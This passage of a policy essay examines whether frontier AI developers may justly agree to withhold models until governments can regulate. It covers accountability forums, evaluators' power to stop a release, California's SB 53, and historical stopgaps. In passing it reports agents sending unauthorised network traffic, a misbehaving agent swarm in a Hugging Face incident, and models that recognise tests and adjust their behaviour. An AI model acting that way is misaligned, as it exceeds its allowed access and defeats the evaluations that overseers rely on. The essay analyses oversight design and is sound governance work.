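Workers also disagree among themselves. A translator might welcome another year before employers can buy a more capable model, while a nurse might want the same model next month to take over paperwork. Employees of the AI companies expressed their views in July through *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees in other industries would probably need their unions to speak for them, and a union would need technical staff to say anything useful about a release. The EU pays the European Trade Union Confederation to take part in standards work for this reason, but the consortium's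 founders have announced nothing similar.

Foreign governments have more power than any of these groups. They can often forbid companies to sell a model in their territory, but they cannot make an American consortium supply a model that its members have decided to withhold. Nor will a ban at home protect a country's hospitals from an attacker who uses the model elsewhere. Under Amodei's plan, companies would agree on standards among themselves, so a democracy with no frontier developer of its own, such as Portugal or Ghana, has no obvious place in the agreement.

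Such a country can look for a supplier that neither Washington nor a few companies in California can cut off, which is what Cohere offers, or download an open model and run it on its own computers. Nobody can take that model back, which makes open weights dangerous but also dependable for a government with no seat in the consortium. If the leading developers wrote a standard that kept the best open models off the market, countries like these would lose more than the United States would.

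## What should the group have to disclose, and who could hold it to account?

A hospital, a patients' group or a country with no seat in the consortium could ask it to explain a decision, and the consortium might publish a report before anyone asked. But none of these outsiders could make it answer a follow-up question, and the power to require answers is a large part of accountability.

### Why publication is not enough

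In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is whoever has to explain itself, in this case the consortium, and the forum is the person or body to which it answers. The relationship has three parts:

- Information: the actor tells the forum what it did and why.
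- Debate: the forum can ask questions and dispute the answers.
- Judgement: the forum decides whether the conduct was acceptable, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister who ignored it.

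A consortium that posted its votes on a website would supply only information, and nobody in particular would have the job of examining it. Bovens also separates accountability from participation, which comes before a decision. A hospital that sat on the committee and voted for a delay would be one of the parties that owed patients an explanation.

Joint decisions make it hard to find out who was responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the earlier invented case, Alder and Birch outvote Cedar and withhold its model for six months. Alder could say it trusted Birch's tests, and Birch could say it followed the group's threshold. A fine on the whole consortium would also punish Cedar, which voted against the delay. Bovens thinks it is morally better to judge people by their own contributions, but a forum can do that only if someone recorded what each of them did.

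### Who is entitled to an answer?

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that accountability requires somebody to have the right to use information and sanctions. In their delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, while in their participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. World Bank officials can therefore be right that they answer to the states that gave the Bank its powers, and critics can also be right that it does not answer to the poor people who live with its policies.

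A consortium would look fairly accountable under the delegation model, because the members that gave it the power to bind them could demand reports and dismiss its staff. The members in turn have shareholders, but these would mostly ask about lost sales. The participation model would entitle hospitals and patients to an answer, but they never gave the consortium any power, so they have none to withdraw. A contract among companies cannot solve this unless it gives outsiders rights they can enforce.

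Several forums would probably have to share the job of holding the group to account. An antitrust court can ask whether the companies restrained trade, and a legislative committee can ask whether delaying a release was wise. Bovens warns that each forum will apply its own standards, so a consortium could satisfy one and fail another. Still, a single forum representing every relevant interest might be too large to question the companies effectively.

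Grant and Keohane also stress that accountability works after the fact, although the prospect of it can deter abuse. They class a veto as a check on power, and impeachment as accountability. If the companies withhold a model, judging that decision afterwards can at least shorten the next delay. But judgement comes too late once they have published a dangerous model's weights, so outsiders also need someone who can intervene beforehand.

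### Named people with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, focuses on this earlier moment. Under its definition, identifiable people and institutions have control when they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome, and when they must answer for failing to do so. Someone who can only warn, audit or publish therefore has no control. Engineers' technical ability to shut a model down is also not enough if nobody has the information, authority, independence and time to order it.

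The paper wants everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation could block a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What is the plan if AI systems start producing their successors too quickly for people to review them?

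To keep the answers from becoming publicity, each must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested its power to stop should say so. According to the paper, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more revealing than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or careless earlier work.

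It then proposes three measures. The first is to name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It adds the outcome later. A supervisor sees the full record, while the public gets a summary that names the owner but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer can object safely.

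Anyone reviewing the record should judge how well people decided given what they knew at the time. If reviewers judged only results, the people deciding would choose whatever was easiest to defend, much as a surgeon can lower his patients' death rate by refusing the sickest ones. Judging decisions this way suits model releases well because nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite choice.

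### Evaluators who can look but not stop

The second measure is a supervisor inside each company. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far promised only embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to bank supervisors. *Who Can Say No?* replies that bank supervisors have three advantages that his plan leaves out. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor over a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. As a last step, the supervisor has the power to act, for instance by freezing a product.

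The paper proposes paying AI supervisors from a pooled fund that an independent body administers. The supervisors could halt training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated capability level, and agents operating outside a closed test environment.

The objection is convincing for irreversible actions such as publishing dangerous weights, because a report can't undo the release. But evaluators who can't stop a release can still contribute to accountability in Bovens's sense if they report to someone who can, as the nuclear industry's inspectors do. So embedded evaluators probably need, at minimum, the right to go directly to a public authority without the company's permission. Even then, an authority with the power to intervene may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest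 powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A power to stop also works in only one direction. It could block a release that all the companies wanted, but it couldn't reverse a joint decision to withhold a model. A patient waiting for a drug would need someone who could overrule that decision. The paper suggests that a supervisor's emergency stops be short, that only an independent body be able to extend them, and that people affected by them have a fast right of appeal. The same rules would suit a consortium's stops.

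The third measure consists of two published times. One is how long a company took from starting to train a new generation of models to having it ready for release. The other is how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. There is no correct ratio between them, and a long review can be a bad one. The paper raises the problem of "review debt", which builds up when a company starts its next model before resolving important questions about the last. In the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand it until an audit in July. For a consortium, the times would also show whether members' models got through review faster than other companies' models.

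A company could publish its decision owners and its two times without anyone else's agreement. The supervisor's stop requires a contract, and the paper concedes that a company could abandon a contract when it mattered most, so lasting supervision would need a law. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's fifty historical examples, such as the Roman tribunes' veto and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, make the proposals easier to understand but are not evidence that the same devices would work for AI.

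### How accountable are existing arrangements?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns Bovens's three parts into a scale and uses it to rate five arrangements for AI oversight, along with nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for overseeing AI.

| Rating | What accountability looks like | Arrangements with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | All three parts work, and an independent forum has enforced its judgements | US regulation of AI medical devices; international nuclear inspections |
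| Adequate | All three parts exist, with gaps in scope or capacity | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Strained | At least one part is badly impaired | Sentencing software in US courts; the EU's AI Act |
| Failing | At least one part is missing | Frontier developers' voluntary commitments |

The US medical regulator publishes summaries of its reviews, questions manufacturers before advisory committees and can recall a device. Anthropic faced nothing comparable when it revised its safety policy in May 2025. Some observers thought the new version was weaker, but Rost notes that no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. The UK institute publishes evaluations and answers to Parliament, but nobody has to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses to show the institute a model before release. A consortium could easily do better by disclosing every refusal.

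Rost also rated five other qualities. Legitimacy and people's ability to contest power over them were the most consistently strained, while the power to correct AI systems seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed. The voluntary commitments had the worst result, failing on four of the six qualities. The developers with the most capable models also had the weakest institutions around them, so Rost cannot tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the problems. Because of this, and because the ratings are one person's judgments of six cases, the scale is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

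The study also shows that disclosure has limits. A court could order a company to publish the formula behind its secret sentencing software, and any statistician could then check it. But an evaluator with a frontier model's weights and training logs might still not know how the model will behave, since some models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Disclosure also achieves little when the same companies write the tests, run them and interpret the results. Readers could not assess either problem from members' scores alone, so a consortium should also disclose who ran each test and whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

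### What California and New York already require

Individual developers in the United States no longer depend entirely on voluntary promises. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, large frontier developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report by the time they release a new model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
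- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This provides a forum for holding companies to account and a penalty for violations, although a hospital cannot sue for that penalty.

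New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

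SB 53 does not require a company to disclose an agreement with other developers, a vote among them, or its reasons for holding a model back. New York's matching reports would not cover these either, and its ownership statement would show who owns Cedar but not what Cedar had agreed with Alder and Birch.

The timing of the reports makes this worse, because the public would learn least about a complete ban. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available for others to use, so if Alder and Birch prevent Cedar's release, Cedar never has to publish one. Cedar might mention the model in its summary of internal risks, but the state keeps those summaries confidential. If the group instead allowed a limited release to hospital security teams, Cedar would have to publish the report.

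Even a published report might not cover the danger to hospitals. Under SB 53, a cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a criminal directed the model at every step could fall outside that definition.

SB 53 could give a consortium's rules some legal force. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates industry best practices. If a company promised in its framework to follow the consortium's safety tests, it could be fined for breaking that promise. The company could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days.

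### How could outsiders challenge a decision?

Companies that consult the public usually choose the questions and look for consensus. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to oppose a company's decisions. They say this requires that people can organise, that several bodies hold enough power to check one another, and that some of the information comes from sources the company doesn't control.

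Their example of successful opposition is Australia's "robodebt" scheme, an unlawful government programme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Exposing it took individual complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a royal commission. If the only way to challenge a consortium were its own complaints form, a similar mistake could last for years.

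Groups such as patients' associations should be able to challenge release decisions. Most existing appeals let one person dispute one result, such as a deleted post, but delaying a model affects every patient who might have used a drug it helped develop. Courts often require proof of a particular injury, and no patient can prove that a drug nobody has developed would have saved them. An appeals panel could accept a patients' association's complaint without that proof and use published criteria to reject complaints made in bad faith.

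The panel's members would need protection from dismissal. Cohen and Suzor report that most of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult it about Taser-equipped drones. Twitter dissolved its safety council after a change of owner. Formal power is also fragile if its holders do not explain their decisions. OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 without giving clear and persuasive reasons, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back.

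Independent information would be particularly useful in a dispute over Cedar's model. Hospitals could report attempted attacks and the progress of their repairs to a public database, so that the three companies would not select all the evidence about the danger. Cohen and Suzor also suggest a right to request documents from AI companies, similar to the right that freedom-of-information laws create for government documents, and random audits of how the companies handle requests.

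### What has to stay secret?

Attackers would benefit from knowing which products have flaws, how the model exploits them, which instructions get past its safeguards, and which hospitals have not installed the repairs. Even a short announcement can be risky, because attackers can learn from it that a certain kind of software is worth examining. Such risks are presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI left their methods and dates of discovery out of the December cryptography statement.

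*Who Can Say No?* would let companies classify what a decision record contains, but not the fact that it exists. SB 53 applies a weaker version of this rule to the documents it requires. A company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A consortium should give the reason for each removal separately, so that readers can tell whether it protects the company's trade secrets or protects others, such as hospitals exposed to an unrepaired flaw.

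Delayed publication works well for flaws that software makers can repair, but not for knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. The delay needs a final date as well as a condition for publication, because the companies could otherwise keep extending it by pointing to another hospital that had not finished installing the repair.

For that kind of knowledge, and during any delay, reviewers with security clearance could read the full record and tell the public whether the evidence supported the decision and whether each removal was justified. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so they should come from more than one country and the companies should not choose them. If the reviewers disagreed with the companies, they would need a regulator or a panel that could act on their findings. Otherwise they would be in the same position as the embedded evaluators.

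Everyone else would depend on a public summary written by the companies. The reviewers should confirm that it leaves out nothing important that is safe to publish.

The companies also have a reason to record as little as possible, because minutes of competitors voting to delay a product would be strong evidence for an antitrust plaintiff. If an antitrust agency reviewed the arrangement in advance, it could make a complete record a condition of its approval.

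### A public record of the vote on Cedar's model

The table is a draft of such a record, and its details are fictional, like the rest of the case. The companies would publish the middle column on the day of the vote and show the right-hand column only to cleared reviewers until a later date.

| Entry | Public from 1 March | For cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cedar may not release its new model before 1 September. The ban ends then unless the members vote again. | – |
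| Danger | The model can break into software that hospitals use. | The products, the flaws and the method |
| Vote | Alder and Birch for, Cedar against, with the name of the executive who cast each vote | Names of employees who objected |
| Reasons | Alder and Birch: hospitals need time for repairs. Cedar: another developer will soon release a similar model. | Evidence about the other developer |
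| Estimates | Chance that the delay prevents an attack: 2% (Alder and Birch), 0.1% (Cedar). Harm from an attack: $300 billion. Cost of delay: $0.5 billion a month. | Test results, and who ran the tests |
| Alternative | Access for approved drug researchers and hospital security teams only: 1.5% chance of preventing an attack, total cost $1 billion. Rejected because an approved user might leak access. | Assessment of the access controls |
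| Interests | Alder expects to launch a competing model during the delay. | The launch date |
| Internal use | Cedar may repair the model but not use it to build another. | Logs of its use |
| Challenge | Any affected group can appeal to an independent panel, which rules within 14 days. | Full record for the panel |
| Remaining details | Public 30 days after the repairs, and by 1 March next year at the latest | – |

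A patients' group could use the middle column to challenge the decision. By Alder and Birch's own figures, the limited release has a higher net gain than the complete ban ($3.5 billion against $3 billion), so the companies chose the worse option. Their stated reason, the possibility of a leak, does not justify the choice, because it is presumably already why they put the chance at 1.5% instead of 2%, so they seem to have counted it twice.

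Alder and Birch might reply that they want extra protection against a catastrophe and would accept a lower expected gain to get it. If so, they should have written that down so that the patients could argue about whether it was worth the wait. The entry on interests raises another question for the patients, since Alder will be selling its own new model while Cedar's stays off the market. The panel could put both questions to the executives who voted and, if their answers were poor, replace the ban with the limited release by mid-March.

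## Can companies justly decide until governments are able to?

Creating an appeals panel, independent reviewers and a regulator to back them up could take years, and frontier models improve in months. Someone who accepts every objection to the companies' authority might still want them to decide together for now, because otherwise nobody would. This stopgap argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models will soon be so dangerous that waiting for ordinary legislation could be disastrous.
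2. Public bodies cannot yet judge these models and control their release.
3. The leading companies can.
4. The companies would do it better together than each on its own.
5. The arrangement will end once public bodies can take over.

The conclusion is that the companies may justly make joint release decisions until governments are able to. The argument needs all five premises. Without the last one, for instance, it would justify permanent rule by the companies.

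Even a sound stopgap argument would not give the companies a full right to decide. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but the cabin still belongs to someone else, so he owes the owner for the furniture and can't stay once the danger has passed.

### Amodei's version

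Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known version of this argument in three essays, although he draws a more modest conclusion from it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

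Amodei proposed that Congress pass a binding law, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft, rather than leave the matter to the companies. Qualified third parties would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only because of one of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

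In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also argued that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate, because society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

In November, Amodei outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Parekh's summary, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training as well as releases. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and wait before using a new model to improve the next one. They could not pass certain capability thresholds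 without matching progress in safety. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block only releases, so within five months he had come to think it needed much wider powers. A stopgap agreement could easily expand in the same way.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of this plan. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it immediately. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

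The 14 days are less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with competitors. If so, the 14 days are a rough measure of how much caution one company thinks it can exercise on its own.

Anthropic needs no authority over others to take these steps, because it is restricting only itself. Amodei's plans depend on the stopgap argument mainly where he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress before a law requires them.

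Outsiders can't easily check his estimate of the danger, but even a modest chance of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a good reason to act. A more serious objection is that the companies are creating the emergency that is supposed to entitle them to decide. Anthropic wants to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

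Feinberg's hiker did not cause the blizzard, whereas AI companies help create the risks they would be managing. A farmer who accidentally sets fire to a field should help put it out, but the accident doesn't give him authority over the fire brigade. This objection therefore weakens the companies' claim to decide for others more than it weakens their reasons for holding back their own models.

### Would the companies do better together?

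In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One thinks publishing would help people develop defences, and mentions the discovery at a conference. All of them mean well, but the most optimistic one makes the decision for the whole group.

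When any one of several people can act alone and the result affects everyone, one person's mistake can harm them all. Suppose five developers each have a similar model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking that a release would be beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. Under a binding majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake for a release to go ahead.

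| Who can release the harmful model | Chance that it comes out |
|---|---|
| One developer | 10% |
| Any of five developers | 41% |
| Five developers, by binding majority vote | 0.9% |
| The same five by majority vote, or one outsider alone | 11% |

The last row shows how much the risk depends on which companies join. A single outsider with a similar model brings it back to about what it would be if the world had only one developer.

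Voting also helps less if the companies often make the same mistakes, which is likely when they use the same tests and want the same customers. If they always agreed, and the outsider agreed with them, the chance would be 10% in every row. Requiring everyone's approval would also increase the risk of withholding beneficial models. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of mistaking a beneficial model for a harmful one, the group would wrongly withhold 41% of beneficial models.

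The unilateralist's curse does not by itself justify giving the group power over its members. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone can defer to what most of the others think, or become more cautious because nobody else has acted. AI companies could exchange their estimates before a release and still decide separately. The curse is also a reason to have one decision instead of five, but a public agency could make that decision as well as a committee of competitors could.

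Competition is a better reason for binding rules. Developers may all agree that a model is dangerous and release it anyway because they expect their competitors to do so, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Individual companies do sometimes pause, as OpenAI did with training after the Hugging Face incident. But no laboratory paused when tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

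Felstead also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would tie a joint pause to test results:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set beforehand.

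A pause that begins only after a failed test is narrower than a general slowdown. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure. If they bind one another, a US court might condemn the agreement as a limit on output without considering its purpose. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

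The companies might not be able to use safety as a defence under competition law. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the law's basic policy.

So premise 3, that the companies can act, is only partly true. They are technically able to hold models back, but they cannot safely agree to do so unless Congress or the antitrust agencies give them some protection. A government that can give that protection can also attach conditions to it. Supporters of a binding stopgap therefore cannot claim that public bodies are completely unable to act, because their plan requires one to act.

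### Is the government unable to act, or unwilling?

Federal action has stalled. In June, Felstead thought the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, but he saw no sign that one was imminent. After its draft order failed, the White House reportedly told the companies planning SAFA to agree among themselves first.

White House officials have also explained why they would rather not compel companies to stop. In a television interview reported in September by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), White House science office director Michael Kratsios said that companies that believe their technology is unsafe should just stop, without anyone forcing them. He added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before.

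If Kratsios is right about the tools, the government is unwilling rather than unable to act. That matters morally because a consortium that imposes common limits after an elected government has decided against acting is replacing the government's judgement with its own, which it wouldn't be doing if no public body could act. Kratsios's invitation to stop was for a company to halt its own work, so Cedar's competitors can't use it to justify halting Cedar's.

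The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September came closer to an official request for joint action. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the accord's four steps concern each company's own controls. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

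Reactions to the accord differed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December a White House task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an auditor. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for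 finishing. The government has some influence, since it could bring six rival companies together and set deadlines for them, but it has no statute to enforce them.

Other public bodies are more willing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Stan reports that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight in September. None of them can easily review an American model before its release, but they could do more if the companies gave them access. US politics may also change, because a new Congress meets in January after midterm elections that Parekh describes as a "blue wave" for the Democrats.

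The companies have a better case on expertise, because public testers may lack the staff and computing power to judge a frontier model within weeks. But if the Commerce Department's testing centre needs engineers, the companies could try lending it some, or paying a compulsory fee towards its work, before deciding in its place.

### Is an improvised government review more legitimate?

The federal government has already begun blocking some releases. Axios traces the government's role as an "industry gatekeeper" to April, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. In June, Trump issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models, and the government blocked Anthropic's latest models the same month. In July, The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that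 officials were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules about who could have access, which means the government was making decisions before it had settled its standards.

VandeHei reported that the administration has blocked several models but named no legal basis. The process has been improvised, and the public can see very little of it. Without published criteria and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration treated two equally dangerous models the same way.

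Such a government may not have a better right to decide than the companies do. Voters chose the president and can replace his party, and Congress and the courts can question his officials, while Alder and Birch face nothing comparable. But an election gives a president only limited powers, and an official who exceeds them cannot simply rely on the election.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1952, after President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger troops in the Korean War. No law authorised this, and within two months the Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress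 opposes it. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden blocking an AI model before its release, the reviews fall into the uncertain category.

Truman at least issued a public order, which the steel companies could challenge in court. If an AI company quietly agrees to an official's request to withhold a model, there is no order to challenge, and a patient who might have benefited from the model may never learn of the request.

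Lazar distinguishes between who exercises power and how they exercise it. An elected government has a better claim to hold this power than a consortium does, but a consortium that published its rules, votes and reasons could exercise it better than officials who review models in secret. Congress could fix the government's defects with one statute that sets criteria, requires reasons and allows appeals, while a consortium cannot give itself a public mandate by improving its procedures.

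A statute would not remove every worry about political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. A government that can block models for safety reasons can also block those of a company it dislikes, and the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk makes this fear reasonable. This risk is a good argument for courts and an independent agency, but it does not give Anthropic's competitors the right to take the agency's place.

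### Do temporary arrangements end?

The most encouraging precedent comes from molecular biology. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, could escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers deferred the experiments as the letter asked.

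In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued official guidelines.

The handover worked partly because the scientists had asked for it from the start. In their 1974 letter, they asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and the committee first met the day after the Asilomar meeting ended. The NIH could also enforce its rules, because a laboratory that broke them risked losing its grants.

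Even so, Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The handover was also incomplete, because the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. When Congress considered a statute in 1977, many biologists lobbied against it, and no such law passed. The biologists may have been right about the risk, since the experiments proved much safer than people had feared, but they were not neutral judges of whether a law should restrict their work.

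Bankers took far longer to hand over their powers. In 1853 New York City's banks founded a clearing house to settle the cheques they held against one another. It came to supervise its members by requiring reports, inspecting them and threatening to expel them. In several panics from 1860 onwards, it issued loan certificates that the members jointly guaranteed, so that banks could pay one another without using scarce cash. The economist Gary Gorton traces the origins of American central banking to clearing houses like this one.

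New York State already supervised banks when the clearing house opened, but federal supervision began only in 1863, and the Federal Reserve did not open until 1914. So for sixty years, banks largely decided which of their competitors to help in a crisis. Non-members were in a weaker position. In October 1907 the Knickerbocker Trust, a non-member, had to suspend payments a day after the bank that cleared its cheques announced that it would stop doing so, and the panic spread.

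Congress then passed its own stopgap. The Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908 let groups of national banks issue emergency currency and set up a commission to study a permanent system. The emergency powers were due to expire in 1914, but Congress extended them by a year because the Federal Reserve was not yet running. Banks used them when war broke out in Europe in August 1914. This is a better model for AI than the clearing house because the powers had an end date, a separate commission was already working on a replacement, and Congress, not the banks, decided on the extension.

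Cases in which a public body eventually took over from companies cannot show how often that happens. American audit firms reviewed one another for 25 years, and the system ended only after the Enron scandal.

A private arrangement may also delay the government regulation that would replace it, just by existing. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) through experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies weakened support for stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

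That last result is a problem for a developer consortium. Admitting Meta, Cohere and every other developer would be fairer to competitors and reduce the risk that one optimist decides for everyone, but it would also make the group more likely to persuade people that no law was necessary. The experiments measured attitudes to environmental policy, so they don't show how Congress would respond to an AI consortium. A consortium might make a law easier to pass by showing that its tests are practical, much as the Asilomar precautions gave the NIH something to build on. But its founders can't count on this and would have to plan for the consortium making one harder to pass.

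### What a stopgap would have to promise

The companies can claim emergency authority only in an emergency, so its scope has to be narrow. They could jointly withhold a capability if its release would soon be dangerous and hard to reverse, and if several developers were close to having it. If the danger were not near, there would be time for a public decision. If the release were easy to reverse, a mistake could be corrected later, and if only one developer were close, there would be no need for a joint decision. Cedar's ability to break into hospital software could qualify, although a complete ban would fail the test of comparative benefit if a limited release did better.

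A general limit on the rate of progress is harder to justify, because it also holds back harmless and beneficial abilities and can save the companies money. Amodei would probably reply that AI improving itself is the most urgent danger, and that no test of a single capability would catch it. But the more such a limit resembles economic policy, the less plausible it is that competitors should set it without a law.

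The consortium itself needs an expiry date, in addition to the end date of each ban. Amodei's estimate suggests a term of about a year. If the danger he described in September 2026 has not appeared by then, the companies should have to make their case again with new evidence. If it has, legislators will have had some time to respond. The members should not be able to renew the term themselves. Lawfare has criticised many state AI laws for lacking sunset clauses, which would prompt an assessment of whether the laws work, and rules that no legislature has passed need such a clause even more.

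The drawback of an expiry date is that the agreement could lapse while a dangerous model was waiting for release. Each company could still hold back its own model, but competition would make this harder. A legislature could reduce the risk by extending the agreement briefly, as Congress did with the emergency currency. If no public body would grant even a brief extension, the companies would have to accept that they no longer had permission to bind one another, however good their reasons.

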